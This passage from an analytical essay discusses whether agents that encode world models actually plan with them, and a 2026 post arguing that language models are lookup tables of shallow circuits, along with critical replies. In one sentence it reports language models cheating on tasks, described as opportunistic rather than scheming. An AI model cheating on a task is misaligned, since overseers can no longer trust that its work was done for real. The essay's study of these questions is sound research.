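An experimenter may recover a model that the agent does not use. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent function encodes a world model, but they do not claim that the agent plans with it.

For example, anyone who knew the scoring could infer a rough dirt rate from the compiled cleaner's threshold, but the cleaner's rule never uses that estimate to predict anything. The theorem extends this kind of inference to many goals, each of which narrows the range a little.

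A reactive agent can pass the whole test. For goals about hits in 100 tries, the cleaner could store a single threshold and go Right if k is below 5, otherwise Left. A few more fixed rules would take it back to A and tell it when to wait. The experimenter would recover 0.05 from this program and find the number 5 in its code, but the program works without predicting or comparing outcomes. It would need a threshold for each combination of state, action and result, which is feasible in a small environment. The original proof needs only n either-or goals for each probability, so stored answers can cover them all.

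A program of realistic size can't store an answer for every goal, because the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. It has to derive answers to new goals from a smaller set of facts, and a world model with a planner is an obvious way to do that. This seems the best argument for expecting lookahead in a small program with very general abilities. But the argument doesn't follow from the theorem, which puts no limit on the program's size. There could also be ways to derive good actions without comparing predicted outcomes.

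Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model, which may be mistaken. Asking the same questions then recovers the agent's model instead of the true environment. But this variant already assumes that the agent has a model and acts in line with it.

A more direct test of whether an agent uses a suspected internal model would be to alter the model and see whether the agent's choices change accordingly. Richens and colleagues see a risk of circularity in using such tests to establish that an agent has a model, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to the alteration comes close to assuming that it has one. The objection is weaker if a researcher knows where the information is and only wants to learn whether the agent's choices depend on it.

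### Language models as tables of circuits

In March 2026, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* applied the agent-structure problem to large language models. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would ruthlessly optimise for their goals. The models didn't seem to do this, and the author suggests they behave capably without an agent's structure.

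In this picture, a model is something like a lookup table whose entries are small programs, or circuits, instead of answers. Each circuit is shallow, meaning it performs only a limited number of sequential steps, because the network has a fixed number of layers. The circuits share weights, so the network can hold far more of them than its width suggests. Another shallow process selects which circuits to run, and the circuits can pass results to one another.

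The author thinks this matches how the models work on problems. They often try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failure to construct a new plan. Misbehaviour such as cheating on a task also looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme. If this is right, developers might make a model safe by finding and removing bad circuits one at a time. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, but calls this extremely speculative.

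Even if the description is accurate, such a model isn't a lookup table in Harwood's sense. Harwood mentions language models as a case where there are more possible inputs than the program could store. A model made of circuits also combines them to compute new results, and whether it is a reactive agent depends on what the combinations do.

Several replies to *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* argued mainly that simple parts can make up a capable whole. One observed that shallow parts place almost no limit on the whole, since simple logic gates can be combined into any program. Another argued that human thoughts may also come from crude mechanisms, and that they achieve impressive things by working together. A model that writes out its reasoning can perform many more steps in sequence than its layers allow. The author concedes that long chains of reasoning may make the lookup-table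 picture irrelevant.

The author and commenters also disagreed about memory. The author sees a bottleneck in each word or part of a word the model writes, because it carries only about ten bits to the next step. Commenters replied that later steps can also use the network's internal states from earlier positions, which hold far more. This matters for lookahead, because comparing several plans requires storing them. The commenters seem right about how these networks work, but information carried this way can only move forward through the layers, so it can't continue indefinitely without passing through the written text.

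The conclusions about safety drew the most criticism. One commenter asked what it could mean for a circuit that does addition to be aligned with anyone's values. Others expected correcting circuits one by one to work only in situations like those in training. These objections seem stronger than the case for the conclusions, which rests on guesses about how many circuits there are and how independently they act.

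*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the same phrase for the behavioural claim that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a model would, for example, play chess far better than a variant with slightly altered rules. The claim could be true of a network that doesn't plan at all or of one that plans badly in unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't show which structure the network has.

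The world-model theorems don't refute the shallow-circuits view either. A network could spread a world model across many shallow circuits, as one commenter on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* pointed out. An experimenter might then recover the model from the network's choices without finding any single part that predicts outcomes and compares them. The post also raises the possibility that the training process does all the optimising. The search would then be in the network's causal history, which Garrabrant's longer version of the claim allows.
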